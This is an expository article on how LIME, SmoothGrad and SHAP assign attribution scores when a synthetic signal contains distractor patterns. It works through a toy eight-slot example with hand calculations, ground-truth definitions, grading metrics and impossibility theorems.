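# How LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP behave when a signal contains distractor patterns

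## How LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP score features, and what a distractor is

LIME (2016), SmoothGrad (2017) and SHAP (2017) are feature attribution methods. Given a model and one input, such as an image or a stretch of sensor readings, they assign each part of the input a score that should reflect how much it contributed to the model's output. People use them when the model, typically a large neural network, is too complicated to interpret directly. All three methods are local, meaning they explain a single prediction and don't describe how the model behaves on other inputs.

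Scores are hard to check on real data because the correct scores are usually unknown. Experimenters can instead make artificial signals. They choose an arrangement of parts that decides the class (the pattern), then add a distractor, which is any structure that does not decide the class but may attract attribution. An explanation that marks the distractor may be wrong, depending on how the method computes its scores and what "correct" means.

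### A signal with one part missing

Take a signal with eight slots, grouped into two positions of four: A1 to A4 and B1 to B4. A slot either holds a pulse of height 1 or is empty, with height 0. The class is positive if at least one position is complete, so the model's rule is

$$f(x)=\max(A_1A_2A_3A_4,\; B_1B_2B_3B_4).$$

The signal to explain has four pulses in A and three in B, with B4 empty. The output is 1 because of A.

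Position B is a near-complete distractor, a copy of the pattern with one pulse missing. It is an unusually difficult distractor because each of its pulses is identical to one in A, and adding the missing pulse would make B decisive too. An explanation that marks all seven pulses describes the rule fairly well in general but is misleading about this signal.

An overlapping distractor is a component unrelated to the class that lies on top of some of the pattern's features. Suppose a slow drift in the sensor shifts the readings in A3, A4 and B1 together, by a random amount that differs from recording to recording. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, built images on this plan:

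$$x=\lambda_1 a\,y+\lambda_2 d\,\rho+\lambda_3\eta.$$

Here $y$ is the class (−1 or 1), $a$ is the pattern, $d$ is the distractor's shape, $\rho$ is a random number drawn independently of the class, and $\eta$ is noise. The three factors $\lambda$ set the strength of each component. Where $a$ and $d$ share pixels, the distractor contaminates the pattern. A model may then use a pixel that contains only the distractor to subtract it from the shared pixels. Such a pixel is called a suppressor variable.

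Some distractors are merely conspicuous. A burst five times the height of a pulse, somewhere outside A and B, would stand out, but the rule doesn't depend on it. The CLEVR-XAI test set, which Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) introduced in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, has many distractors of this kind. Its rendered scenes contain 3 to 10 objects, and a question such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of concerns only one of them. The kinds of distractor can overlap. A large cyan sphere in the same scene would differ from the description only in size, much as B is only one pulse short of being complete.

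### LIME hides parts and fits a line

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a complex model with a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one in some region around a single input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) first describes the input as a list $x'$ of parts that are present (1) or absent (0). For text, the parts are words. For images, they are super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, and LIME hides a super-pixel by greying it out. The replacement value is whatever the explainer puts in place of a hidden part.

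LIME then makes altered copies. Each copy keeps a random selection of the parts that are present, and the size of the selection is random too. The program runs the model on every copy and records the output. Hiding A2 and B1 in the running example leaves three pulses in A and two in B, so the rule returns 0. Next comes a weight for each copy, which shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original:

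$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right).$$

With Euclidean distance, hiding $k$ pulses of height 1 gives $D^2=k$. If the width is set so that $\sigma^2=4$, a copy missing two pulses gets a weight of 0.61 and a copy missing six gets 0.22. The altered copies and their weights make up the neighbourhood that LIME uses to compute its explanation.

Finally LIME fits a linear model $g$ to the recorded outputs:

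$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\;\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\left(f(z)-g(z')\right)^2+\Omega(g).$$

The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity, and in the original version it forbids more than $K$ non-zero coefficients. Solving the problem with this limit exactly takes too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues first select $K$ parts with the Lasso (a regression that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero) and then refit those $K$ by least squares. The refitted coefficients are the attribution scores.

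A linear explanation describes an all-or-nothing rule poorly. Hiding one pulse in A drops the output from 1 to 0, and hiding a second has no further effect. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged more generally that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the explanation fits the altered copies and showing that measurement to the user.

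B4's LIME score also depends on how the user codes an empty slot. LIME samples only from the parts that are present, so if the slot is coded as absent, LIME never alters it and gives it no score, regardless of how the model uses it. If the slot is coded as a patch with height 0, hiding it might change the model's output, depending on the replacement value. The user makes this choice before running LIME and can easily make it without noticing.

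### SmoothGrad averages slopes

SmoothGrad starts from the gradient. Let $S_c(x)$ be the model's score for class $c$. The map

$$M_c(x)=\partial S_c(x)/\partial x$$

gives, for each pixel or slot, how much a tiny change there would move the class score. For image networks such maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, conjectured that the slopes fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, and followed one pixel's derivatives along a path between two images that a person cannot tell apart. The derivatives changed substantially on the way. Their remedy was to add random noise to the input, compute the map, repeat, and average:

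$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}M_c(x+\varepsilon_j),\qquad \varepsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well and that using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. There were no known answers to compare the maps with, so both settings were judged by how the maps looked, above all by whether the highlights fell on the object a person would point to. This is weak support for using the same settings in a distractor test, since a map can look tidy and highlight the wrong features.

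Because the slope is local, a feature can have a strong effect overall but almost no slope at the input in question, where the output is already near its limit. This is called saturation. Whether it occurs in the running example depends on how the designer writes the rule. The product formula above is not saturated at this signal. Its slope is 1 at each slot in A and 0 at each slot in B, so SmoothGrad can use it. The designer could instead use a hard threshold, where the output jumps from 0 to 1 once every slot in a position exceeds one half. This rule agrees with the formula on all signals made of full and empty slots, but it is flat on either side of the jump, so SmoothGrad would return zero for every slot.

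Unlike LIME's hiding step, taking the gradient works on empty slots as well as full ones, so B4 can receive a score. However, many programs multiply the gradient by the input value, so a slot of height 0 always scores 0. Smilkov and colleagues gave the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, the multiplied map can never highlight the ball. They also saw a reason to multiply, since weight times value is a natural measure of a feature's contribution to the total in a linear model.

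### SHAP shares out the output

SHAP (from "Shapley additive explanations") borrows its formula from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a joint gain among players. The features are the players. A value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and feature $i$ receives the average change it brings on joining the others:

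$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\left(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right).$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and the fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For example, if a rule outputs 1 when two pulses are both present and 0 otherwise, whichever pulse joins later raises the output from 0 to 1. Each pulse joins later in half of the orders, so each scores ½.

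What does it mean for a model to "know" only some features? Most models need a full input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined the value function as the expected output given the known features,

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\left(f(z)\mid z_S\right),$$

and then simplified it in two stages. If the features are independent, the program can fill the unknown slots with values drawn from other data (the background) and average the outputs. If the model is also linear, it can put in the background average once and skip the averaging of outputs. Neither assumption holds in general. For a linear model with weights $w_i$ and independent features the result is short enough to read at a glance:

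$$\phi_i=w_i\left(x_i-\mathbb E(x_i)\right).$$

An empty slot therefore scores $-w_i\,\mathbb E(x_i)$, which is zero only if the model ignores the slot or the slot averages zero in the background data. So SHAP can count an absence as evidence, and how much it counts depends on the background data.

The case for Shapley's formula over other ways of sharing credit rests on a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive explanation has all three of these properties: the scores and a base value sum to the model's output; a feature missing from the input scores zero; and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. The missing-feature property applies only to features coded as absent, so it doesn't settle the score of B4, which is coded as present with height 0.

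With eight slots there are 256 subsets to evaluate, which is no trouble. With hundreds of features exact computation is hopeless, and KernelSHAP estimates the scores by regression. It resembles LIME closely: make copies with parts hidden, run the model, fit a weighted linear model. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, a comparison of explanation methods from 2022, puts *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) 

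to its readers as a question about local approximation, and it writes KernelSHAP as a linear fit to copies in which every hidden feature becomes zero. In that version hiding B4 changes nothing, since B4 is zero already.

What separates KernelSHAP from LIME is mostly the weighting. For $M$ features, a copy $z'$ that keeps $|z'|$ of them has the weight

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}.$$

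With eight slots, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.125 to a copy that keeps either seven slots or only one, and about 0.006 to a copy that keeps four. LIME's weight, by contrast, always falls as more slots are removed. KernelSHAP also gives infinite weight to the fully blank and fully intact signals, which forces the scores to add up. The choice of weighting matters most for non-linear rules like the one here. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reported that the two weightings divide non-linear effects among the features in significantly different ways.

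### Perturbing and differentiating

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) classes LIME and SHAP as perturbation methods and SmoothGrad as a gradient method, as does *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025). LIME and KernelSHAP need only the model's outputs, so they work on any model that returns a number. SmoothGrad also perturbs the input, but it computes the gradient at each noisy copy, so the model must be differentiable.

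The line is thinner than it looks. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a variant of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to continuous features, gives every copy the same weight and drops the limit on the number of coefficients. They proved that with the same noise this variant and SmoothGrad agree on average. For independent noise of equal variance in each feature, both give feature $i$ the score

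$$\operatorname{cov}(f(a),a_i)/\sigma^2,$$

where $a$ is a noisy copy of the input. In words, a feature scores highly if the output tends to rise and fall with the noise in it. Galinkin took the result to suggest that the choice between perturbing and differentiating is, on average, no meaningful way to tell methods apart. That goes further than the theorem does. Ordinary LIME blanks out whole parts, and a blanked pulse is a much larger change than a slightly noisy one.

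### What counts as the right answer

The ground truth in a distractor test is the set of features that should receive attribution. The experimenter fixes this set in advance by how they make the data or the model. There are several reasonable ways to define it, and not all of them select A's four slots, the obvious choice in the running example.

Wilming and colleagues proposed a definition based on the data, under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the class. Suppose independent coin flips decide which slots hold pulses. The class is then positive in 18% of signals with a pulse in B4 and in 6% of signals without one, so B4 is informative, and so are the other seven slots. Now suppose instead that every recording, positive or negative, has the same three pulses in B and an empty B4. Then no slot in B is associated with the class, even though the model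 and the signal are the same as before and only the other recordings differ. Under this definition, each feature is also tested separately, so if the class depended on whether exactly one of two coin-flip pulses was present, neither pulse could count as important.

Another definition is based on which features the model uses. For a linear model, these are the features with non-zero coefficients. Wilming and colleagues did not attempt a precise definition for other models, and the running example suggests why. The rule uses all eight slots, but for this signal, changing any one slot in B leaves the output at 1, while removing any one pulse from A changes it to 0.

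Another approach identifies which features are sufficient or necessary for the output. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both using $f_S(x)$, the average output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the rest are hidden, meaning drawn from a reference distribution. A set $S$ is sufficient if $f_S(x)$ is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the original output. It is necessary if hiding only $S$ brings the average output within $\epsilon$ of its value when all features are hidden.

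With empty slots as the replacement, the smallest sufficient set is A1 to A4. The smallest necessary set is any single pulse from A, because losing one reduces the output to that of a blank signal. A program that searches for the smallest necessary set would therefore return an arbitrary one of the four pulses. With coin flips as the replacement and a tolerance of 0.1, the smallest sufficient set is still A1 to A4, but the smallest necessary set grows to any three of them. Requiring both sufficiency and necessity, as the same paper recommends, favours all of A when the replacement is empty slots.

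| Meaning of "right" | A's four pulses | B's three pulses | B's empty slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to the class, slots filled by coin flips | yes | yes | yes |
| Linked to the class, B identical in every recording | yes | no | no |
| Enters the model's rule | yes | yes | yes |
| Changes this output when altered alone | yes | no | no |
| In the smallest sufficient set | all four | no | no |
| In the smallest necessary set, blank replacement | any one | no | no |
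| In the smallest necessary set, coin-flip replacement | any three | no | no |

The empty slot B4 is the hard case. Fixing only B1, B2 and B3 and filling the other slots by coin flip gives an average output of 0.53. Fixing B4 as empty too lowers the average to 0.06, because B can no longer be complete. In that sense, the empty slot is strong evidence against the positive class. A method that gives B4 a negative score has measured how the expected output changes as more of the signal becomes known, which is different from measuring what makes this output 1. A test that counts only A's slots as correct will still mark the score as an error, even though the arithmetic is right.

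Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, objected more generally to fixed answers. They argue that a single correct answer per input ignores which model is being explained, and that a single answer per model, such as a linear model's coefficients, ignores the input. A model with hand-set weights can avoid both objections if its answer key changes with the signal, marking A's slots in this example and B's slots for a signal in which only B is complete. The correct answer is harder to establish for a trained model. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for making synthetic time series with planted features, described the usual assumption that an accurate model must rely on the planted feature if nothing else in the data separates the classes. This assumption fails if the generator accidentally creates another difference between the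 classes and the model uses that instead.

Arras and colleagues saw no single way to define which objects were relevant to the complex questions in CLEVR-XAI, so they made several answer masks for these questions, ranging from one covering only the uniquely identified objects to one covering every object in the scene.

### Grading an explanation

Suppose a method returns the following scores for the running example, and A's four slots are the ground truth.

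| A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Precision among the top $k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that belong to the ground truth. The top three are A1, A2 and A3, so precision at 3 is 1. B1 comes fourth, so precision at 4 is 0.75. Relevance rank accuracy, which Arras and colleagues introduced, sets $k$ to the size of the ground truth, which is four here, so it is also 0.75. Their relevance mass accuracy is the sum of the scores inside the ground truth divided by the sum of all scores, which is 0.80 here.

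The area under the precision-recall curve does not require a fixed $k$. The usual estimate is the average of the precision at each correct feature in the ranking. The precision is 1 at A1, A2 and A3. It is 0.67 at A4, which ranks sixth, because four of the first six features are correct. The average is 0.92. A random ranking would score around 0.5 because half of the slots are correct, so Baer's package can adjust the score for the share of correct features.

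Ranking scores miss a failure that near-complete distractors are likely to cause. If each slot in A scores 0.13 and each slot in B scores 0.12, rank accuracy and the area under the curve are both a perfect 1, but mass accuracy is 0.52 because almost half of the attribution is on the distractor. Rawal and colleagues similarly criticized agreement scores based on rank and sign because these scores cannot distinguish a linear model with weights 0.99 and 0.01 from one with weights 0.99 and 0.98.

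Mass accuracy has a weakness too, because it depends on how the grader handles negative scores. If B4 in the table above changes from 0 to −0.25, mass accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.64 when the grader takes absolute values, and stays at 0.80 when the grader sets negative scores to zero. If the grader does neither, it rises to 1.07, which is no longer a proportion. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of converting their maps to positive values before grading, and reported the best result for each method and score.

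## What the mathematics predicts when a copy of the pattern lacks one part

The eight-slot signal is small enough to work out every score by hand. Position A holds four pulses, and position B holds three and lacks B4. For these calculations the model adds the two positions instead of taking the maximum:

$$f(x)=[\text{A complete}]+[\text{B complete}],$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the position is complete and 0 if it isn't. The output for this signal is still 1, but filling B4 would now raise it to 2. Adding also simplifies the arithmetic. SHAP's scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each model, and the same goes for LIME if it keeps all its coefficients, so A and B can be worked out separately. The numbers for this signal are original calculations, not published results, and most need only a calculator. All eight slots count as present, including the empty one, so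 an explainer may hide B4.

### Emptying the hidden slots

Suppose the explainer hides a slot by setting it to zero. In every order in which SHAP can add the slots, position A becomes complete only when the last of its four slots is added. Each of the four comes last among them in a quarter of the orders, so each scores 0.25. B4 is already zero, so hiding it changes nothing. B is therefore never complete, and all its slots score 0.

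The simplest version of LIME hides each slot with probability ½, gives every altered copy of the signal the same weight and fits a linear model with all eight coefficients. Because each slot is hidden independently, its coefficient is the average output when it is kept minus the average output when it is hidden. When A1 is kept, the output is 1 if the other three slots of A are kept too, which happens in one copy out of eight, and when A1 is hidden, the output is always 0. A's slots therefore score 0.125 each, and B's slots again score 0.

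Both methods use the same outputs and differ only in how they average them. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, describe a family of methods by what replaces a hidden feature and how the method combines the resulting outputs. In their terms, SHAP combines outputs with the Shapley value, and this LIME's difference of averages is the Banzhaf value, also from game theory. The Shapley value gives each subset size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives each subset the same weight. The one subset that matters for A1 (the other three slots of A, all kept) therefore gets a weight of 1/4 in SHAP and 1/8 in this LIME.

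LIME's usual distance weights change the size of A's scores but leave B's at zero. With $\sigma^2=4$, a copy with $k$ pulses hidden has weight $e^{-k/4}$. The fit is the same as if LIME had kept each pulse with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/4})=0.56$, so each slot in A scores $0.56^3\approx0.18$. A narrower neighbourhood moves the score closer to 1, the full effect of removing one pulse. Experimenters have varied this width in tests on hand-built models with less tidy rules.

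So far the distractor has scored 0 under both the sum and the maximum. This result depends on the replacement value, because emptying slots can never complete B. If the explainer instead fills every hidden slot with a pulse, A is complete in every copy, and B is complete whenever B4 is hidden. Both methods then give B4 a score of −1 and everything else 0. Similarly, an image explainer that hides dark patches by painting them white could complete a pattern by hiding part of it.

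### Filling the hidden slots at random

A less extreme choice is to fill each hidden slot with a pulse half of the time and average the outputs. Suppose $k$ of A's slots are known. The other $4-k$ all hold pulses with probability $(1/2)^{4-k}$, so the expected contribution of A rises from 1/16 when nothing is known to 1 when everything is. The four slots play identical roles and share the rise equally:

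$$\phi_{A}=\tfrac14\left(1-\tfrac1{16}\right)=\tfrac{15}{64}\approx0.234.$$

In B the empty slot is decisive. If $b$ of B's three pulses are known when B4 joins, the expected contribution of B drops from $(1/2)^{4-b}$ to 0. The values 0, 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely for $b$, so

$$\phi_{B4}=-\tfrac14\left(\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac18+\tfrac14+\tfrac12\right)=-\tfrac{15}{64}\approx-0.234.$$

B's four scores must add up to the total change in B's expected contribution, which is $0-1/16$. That leaves 11/64 for the three pulses, or 11/192 ≈ 0.057 each.

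In the LIME calculation a pulse of the original signal survives in a copy with probability ¾, since LIME keeps it half of the time and the random filling restores half of the rest. B4 holds a pulse with probability ¼. Keeping a pulse instead of hiding it raises its own chance of being there from ½ to 1, and keeping B4 lowers its chance from ½ to 0. Hence

$$\begin{aligned}
w_{A}&=\left(\tfrac34\right)^3\cdot\tfrac12\approx0.211,\\
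w_{B1}&=\left(\tfrac34\right)^2\cdot\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12\approx0.070,\\
w_{B4}&=-\left(\tfrac34\right)^3\cdot\tfrac12\approx-0.211,
\end{aligned}$$

and B2 and B3 score the same as B1. The table adds the scores for the maximum, the rule that the signal started with.

| Rule | Hidden slots become | Method | Each slot in A | B1, B2, B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | empty | SHAP | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
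| Sum | empty | LIME | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | a pulse, always | both | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | a pulse, half of the time | SHAP | 0.234 | 0.057 | −0.234 |
| Sum | a pulse, half of the time | LIME | 0.211 | 0.070 | −0.211 |
| Maximum | a pulse, half of the time | SHAP | 0.217 | 0.040 | −0.110 |
| Maximum | a pulse, half of the time | LIME | 0.189 | 0.048 | −0.144 |

Under the sum, the negative score on the empty slot B4 has the right sign, because adding a pulse there would double the output. The size of the score is harder to interpret. Adding the pulse would raise this signal's output by 1, but the SHAP score has a magnitude of only 0.234 because it averages over fillings in which B lacks other pulses as well. Under the maximum, the score isn't a counterfactual about this signal. Filling B4 leaves the output at 1 because A is already complete, yet SHAP still gives the slot −0.110. That score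 comes entirely from fillings in which A has lost a pulse and B could have supplied the maximum instead.

The small positive scores on B's three pulses are harder to defend. Emptying B1 changes nothing on this signal under either rule, because B is already incomplete. Hiding one slot at a time, with the same random filling, would give B1 to B3 exactly 0 under the sum rule, A's slots 0.5 and B4 −0.5. The three pulses get credit only when the explainer hides B4 along with other slots and the filling happens to complete B.

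With A's four slots as the ground truth, the SHAP scores for the sum have a mass accuracy of 0.70 when scored by absolute value and 0.85 when negative scores are set to zero. Using absolute values also makes B4 tie with A's slots for the highest score.

Suppose that instead of using independent coin flips, the explainer draws its fillings from recordings in which each position is either complete or lacks only its fourth pulse, with equal odds. The first three slots of A and B are then always full, so hiding them has no effect. SHAP and the unweighted LIME both give A4 a score of 0.5, B4 a score of −0.5, and the other six slots 0. This is awkward for anyone designing a distractor test, because filling the dataset with near-complete distractors removes three of the four pattern slots from the explanation. The scores still correctly reflect that only the fourth pulse distinguishes a complete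 position from an incomplete one in these data.

Sampling replacement values to fit the visible slots, an option Lin and colleagues list, doesn't help here because A4 and B4 vary independently and the other slots don't vary at all. Tests on real images have also compared replacement values, but the correct answer is seldom this clear in those tests.

### Saturation and the position of the threshold

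SmoothGrad needs a differentiable formula. For the sum $A_1A_2A_3A_4 + B_1B_2B_3B_4$, the slope is 1 at each slot in A, 0 at B's three pulses and 1 at B4, because a small rise in B4 would begin to complete B. Averaging over independent, zero-mean noise of any strength leaves these slopes unchanged. The gradient at B4 is positive and SHAP's score was negative, but the two are consistent, because the gradient describes how the output would change if B4 rose, while SHAP compares B4's present low value with the background.

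A neural network is more likely to sum the pulses and pass the total through a smooth threshold. Let $m$ be the sum of the four slots in a position, and let the position contribute

$$s(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-8(m-3.4)}}.$$

Position A, the pattern, has $m=4$ and contributes 0.992. Position B, the distractor, has $m=3$ and contributes 0.039. In practice, then, the model responds only to complete positions. The gradient with respect to any slot in a position is $8s(1-s)$, or 0.065 for A and 0.301 for B, so it is more than four times as large on the distractor as on the pattern.

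A is saturated, with its contribution almost at the maximum of 1. B's contribution is near the minimum, but its sum is only 0.4 below the threshold, while A's is 0.6 above, so the curve is steeper at B. Raising the threshold to 3.6 swaps the two distances and therefore the slopes. At 3.5, all eight slots tie at 0.141. All three thresholds separate a sum of 3 from a sum of 4, so training on signals with only full and empty slots does little to determine which one a network learns.

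SHAP and LIME give nearly the same scores for the smooth model as for the exact rule. With emptied slots and a threshold of 3.4, SHAP gives each slot in A 0.248 and each of B's pulses 0.013, close to the 0.25 and 0 of the exact rule. Lin and colleagues proved more generally that if two models nearly agree on the altered inputs an explainer produces, their outputs with features hidden nearly agree too, and so do the resulting scores. Emptying slots leaves every slot either full or empty, and on those inputs the smooth model and the exact rule are almost the same. The gradient depends on how the model behaves between full and empty.

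Galinkin lists saturation among the problems that SmoothGrad addresses. If the noise in each slot has a standard deviation of 0.15, in the middle of the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommended, the sum of four slots varies with a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging the slope over this variation gives 0.288 for A and 0.595 for B. A's score has risen more than fourfold and B's has nearly doubled, but the distractor still scores about twice as high.

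More noise would narrow the gap further but never close it. The slope curve is symmetric about the threshold and falls on both sides, and it keeps this shape when blurred with Gaussian noise. The position whose sum is closer to the threshold therefore scores higher at every noise level. For this model, the ranking is wrong because of where the threshold lies, so changing SmoothGrad's settings cannot correct it.

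If the model takes the maximum of the two contributions, noise has the opposite effect. The plain gradient passes only through the larger contribution, so B's slots score exactly 0 and A's score 0.065. With noise of 0.5 per slot, A's sum exceeds B's by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt8\approx1.41$, so B's sum is larger in about 24% of draws. SmoothGrad averages over all draws and gives about 0.22 to each slot in A and 0.10 to each slot in B. With noise of 0.15, B's sum is larger in fewer than 1% of draws and the problem almost disappears.

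| Formula | Noise per slot | Each slot in A | B1, B2, B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products, added | any | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Smooth threshold at 3.4, added | none | 0.065 | 0.301 | 0.301 |
| Smooth threshold at 3.4, added | 0.15 | 0.288 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| Smooth threshold at 3.5, added | none | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Smooth threshold at 3.6, added | none | 0.301 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Smooth threshold at 3.4, maximum | none | 0.065 | 0 | 0 |
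| Smooth threshold at 3.4, maximum | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

B4, the position of the distractor's missing pulse, gets the same score as its neighbours wherever the formula depends only on the sum. Multiplying the gradient by the input would remove B4's score but not the scores of the distractor's three pulses.

### When LIME and SmoothGrad agree

It is tempting to conclude that methods which perturb the input find the pattern and methods which differentiate the model find the distractor. The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues shows why this is the wrong lesson. Over noisy copies $a$ of the input $x$, their continuous LIME chooses the weights $w$ and intercept $b$ that minimise

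$$\mathbb E\left[(f(a)-w^\top a-b)^2\right],\qquad a\sim\mathcal N(x,\sigma^2I).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b=\mathbb E[f(a)]-w^\top x$. Put this back into the condition for $w$ and the result is the usual regression formula. Since the noise in different features is independent, it is simply

$$w_i=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(f(a),a_i)}{\sigma^2}.$$

SmoothGrad averages the slope over the same noisy copies. Write $p(a)$ for the density of the noise distribution. A Gaussian density has the convenient property that $\partial p/\partial a_i=-(a_i-x_i)\,p(a)/\sigma^2$, so integration by parts can move the derivative from the model to the density:

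$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}\right]=-\int f(a)\frac{\partial p}{\partial a_i}\,da=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int f(a)(a_i-x_i)\,p(a)\,da=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(f(a),a_i)}{\sigma^2}.$$

The two methods therefore return the same scores on average. Agarwal and colleagues derive the second formula from this identity, which statisticians call Stein's lemma, and also prove the result for correlated noise.

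The theorem is stated for any function, but integration by parts requires a function without jumps. The hard threshold at one half has a jump, so it is an exception. SmoothGrad gives every slot zero, while Continuous LIME's scores still depend on how often the noise pushes a slot across the threshold. With noise of 0.5, Continuous LIME gives 0.29 to each slot in A, 0.05 to each of B's pulses and 0.29 to B4. Ordinary neural networks have no jumps, so the exception matters mainly for hand-built rules and decision trees.

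In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad and continuous LIME on small neural networks trained on one simulated dataset and two real ones, which covered company bankruptcies and online shopping. The two methods gave nearly the same scores with as few as 100 noisy copies, far fewer than the theory requires. SmoothGrad converged faster than continuous LIME, and both converged more slowly on a bankruptcy model with 86% accuracy than on one with 96%.

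For the smooth threshold at 3.4, continuous LIME with noise of 0.15 must also give A's slots 0.288 and B's 0.595, exactly matching SmoothGrad. For the same model, the unweighted LIME that empties slots gives A's slots 0.134 and B's 0.010. The two versions of LIME therefore rank the positions in opposite orders. The ranking here depends on whether a method changes every slot slightly or removes some completely.

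*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* describes eight methods as ways of fitting a linear model to a complex one. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the error of the fit. SmoothGrad is included because it averages the model's slopes across noisy copies of the input, and that average is the weight vector that best matches those slopes by squared error.

Besides agreement in expectation, Agarwal and colleagues proved that neither method's scores can change abruptly when the input moves slightly. The limit on this change loosens as the model's steepest slope grows or the noise shrinks. This stability does not protect against distractors. SmoothGrad's wrong ranking of B in the example above stays nearly the same for nearby signals.

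### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In the running example, where signals are made of full and empty slots, the best linear formula for [A complete] + [B complete] is off by 0.75 on at least one signal, although the outputs only range from 0 to 2. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* calls the general result a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the worst-case error of the best simple model over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least $d$. The proof finds the input where the explanation does worst and builds a neighbourhood that includes it. If the complex model is linear, then $d=0$ and the theorem doesn't imply any error. The paper recommends checking that a method recovers such a model exactly. This is a sensible minimum test, but it can't distinguish between methods on an all-or-nothing rule.

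This theorem leaves open the possibility that an explanation is reliable near the input it was made for. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for an important class of methods even that can fail. Their theorem concerns methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

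$$\sum_j\Phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)].$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which averages the slopes along a straight path from a baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the standard axioms tend to lead to similar attributions.

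The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline gives some probability to values outside the range of interest. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any way under consideration near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks, which are themselves piecewise linear, satisfy the second assumption.

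Now suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output changes as one feature moves slightly, for example that it rises or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution scores. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for every complete and linear method and every way of using its scores,

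$$\text{specificity}\le1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin achieves equality. The scores can't guarantee anything better.

A model with a single slot is enough to see why. Let the slot hold a pulse of height 1, and let the baseline be full or empty with equal probability. Completeness forces the score to be

$$\Phi=h(1)-\tfrac12\bigl(h(0)+h(1)\bigr)=\tfrac12\bigl(h(1)-h(0)\bigr).$$

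If $h(z)=z$, the score is 0.5 and a stronger pulse raises the output. A second model rises from 0 at $z=0$ to 1.2 at $z=0.8$, then falls through 1 at $z=1$. It also scores 0.5, but a stronger pulse lowers its output. Changing either model far from the input so that $h(0)=1$ makes the score zero, even though the model behaves the same near $z=1$. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, since a model may depend on only one of them.

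A positive SHAP score doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature. Similarly, in the near-complete distractor, B1 scored 0.057 with random filling, although emptying it doesn't change this output.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a user who knows little about the model can read its local behaviour off the scores. It does not show that SHAP will mark a distractor, and with emptied slots SHAP identified A perfectly. In a distractor test on a hand-built model, the designer knows the rule and can check the scores against it. The theorem also does not cover LIME or SmoothGrad, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the plain gradient always reveals whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. Removing a whole pulse is too large a change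 for that result to apply, and the gradient did badly in that test above.

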